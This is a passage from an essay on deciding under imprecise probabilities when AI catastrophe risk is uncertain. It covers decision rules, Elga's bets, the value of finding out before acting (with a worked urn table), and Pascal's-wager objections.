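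Some sets of priors are so wide that evidence cannot narrow them. If someone accepts every prior strictly between 0% and 100%, the set still covers that whole range after any finite amount of evidence. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines this problem, which is especially awkward for people who chose a wide set because they had little evidence.

When the range gives no verdict, the choice depends on the decision rule. One rule, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range, so it allows both taking and rejecting the costly measure. A cautious rule judges each option by its worst expected result. For the costly measure, this means using only the top of the range, 10%, which is above the 5% threshold, so the rule supports the measure. A rule that puts the burden of proof on restrictions, as Narayanan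 and Kapoor do, would rely on the bottom of the range, which favors rejecting the measure. Bradley, who applies several such rules to climate policy in a doctoral thesis, concludes that deciding under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

Critics think that using a range of probabilities leads to bad decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on the same event. The first wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain, yet someone whose probability for the event is a range from 10% to 80% may refuse both. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga hasn't shown that a single probability is needed to avoid such mistakes.

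A contributor to *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* also objects that the decision depends on how someone divides their uncertainty between the set of probabilities and the individual probabilities in it. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right prior averages them to 5.05%, just enough to justify the costly measure, while someone who refuses to weight them gets no answer.

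### When the spread matters as well as the average

A single average probability is enough for a simple yes-or-no decision, but not for deciding whether to investigate first. Bates raised this in the comments on the 2022 simulation, stressing that low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different strategies.

One commenter replied with an example about urns. Suppose we have a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball. That 10% could come from an even chance of an urn with 9.9% dangerous balls or one with 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. The table shows the costly measure's net gain if it cuts the risk by 40% whichever urn we have.

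| Possible risks | Gain if we act without finding out | Gain if we find out first and then decide | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1% | $2 trillion | $2 trillion | nothing |
| 1% or 19% | $2 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 0.1% or 99.1% | $2 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

Finding out which risk is right is valuable only if it could change the decision. Both risks in the first pair are above the 5% threshold, so we'd act either way. With the other pairs, we could save the $2 trillion if we learned that the risk was low.

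That assumes research can answer the question in time. Astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could likewise show whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger. But the 2023 study of sceptical and concerned forecasters found few questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two groups much closer together. The title of Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026) describes the problem. If waiting halved the costly measure's effect, the gain from first finding out whether the risk is 1% or 19% would fall from $2.8 trillion to $0.9 trillion, which is less than the $2 trillion gain from acting at once.

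The spread also matters when a measure works only in some worlds. Suppose the costly measure cuts the risk by 40% where it is 0.1%, but has no effect where it is 99.1%. The overall risk is 10%, but the measure prevents an expected loss of only $36 billion, compared with $4 trillion if it worked everywhere. If it worked only where the risk is 99.1%, it would prevent almost the full $4 trillion. A planner therefore has to multiply risk by effectiveness in each world and then average the results, because multiplying average risk by average effectiveness can give an answer a hundred times too high.

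The commenter mainly argued that the spread means little until we know which part of the process a measure can change. Suppose a quarter of experts think building safe AI will be easy and the rest think it hopeless. If the answer is already fixed, safety work may achieve little. But if the experts disagree about something people can influence, such as whether careless developers will have access to the technology, a policy could change the difficulty, and working on it could be very valuable. Bates's survey answers are consistent with both readings, so they don't show whether low-risk worlds make safety work less worthwhile.

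### When the loss is enormous

In the formula, a larger loss means a lower threshold. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which could make L a million times larger. The costly measure's threshold would then drop from 5% to 0.000005%. Even Thorstad's 0.00002% is four times that, so it would not justify rejecting the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. They worry that such reasoning would make AI everyone's top priority whatever the evidence.

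One reply is to ignore probabilities below some floor, but any floor is arbitrary, and small risks accumulate. A floor of one in a million would exclude an annual risk of one in two million, even though that risk adds up to one in 20,000 over a century.

When the possible loss is huge, a small chance that a restriction will make catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, gets the same enormous weight as a small chance that it will prevent one. The size of the loss therefore can't settle whether to adopt the restriction. That depends on whether the restriction is more likely to help or to harm.

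The comparison with Pascal also fits some estimates much better than others. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance of people building something within a decade that humanity might not survive is enough to justify precaution. Most people would take a 1% chance of a plane crash seriously. One commenter rejected the 1% figure and added that research on systems that don't exist yet can't make them safer. If that second claim is right, e is close to zero and the research fails the threshold test at almost any probability, unless the loss is so large that even a tiny e is enough.
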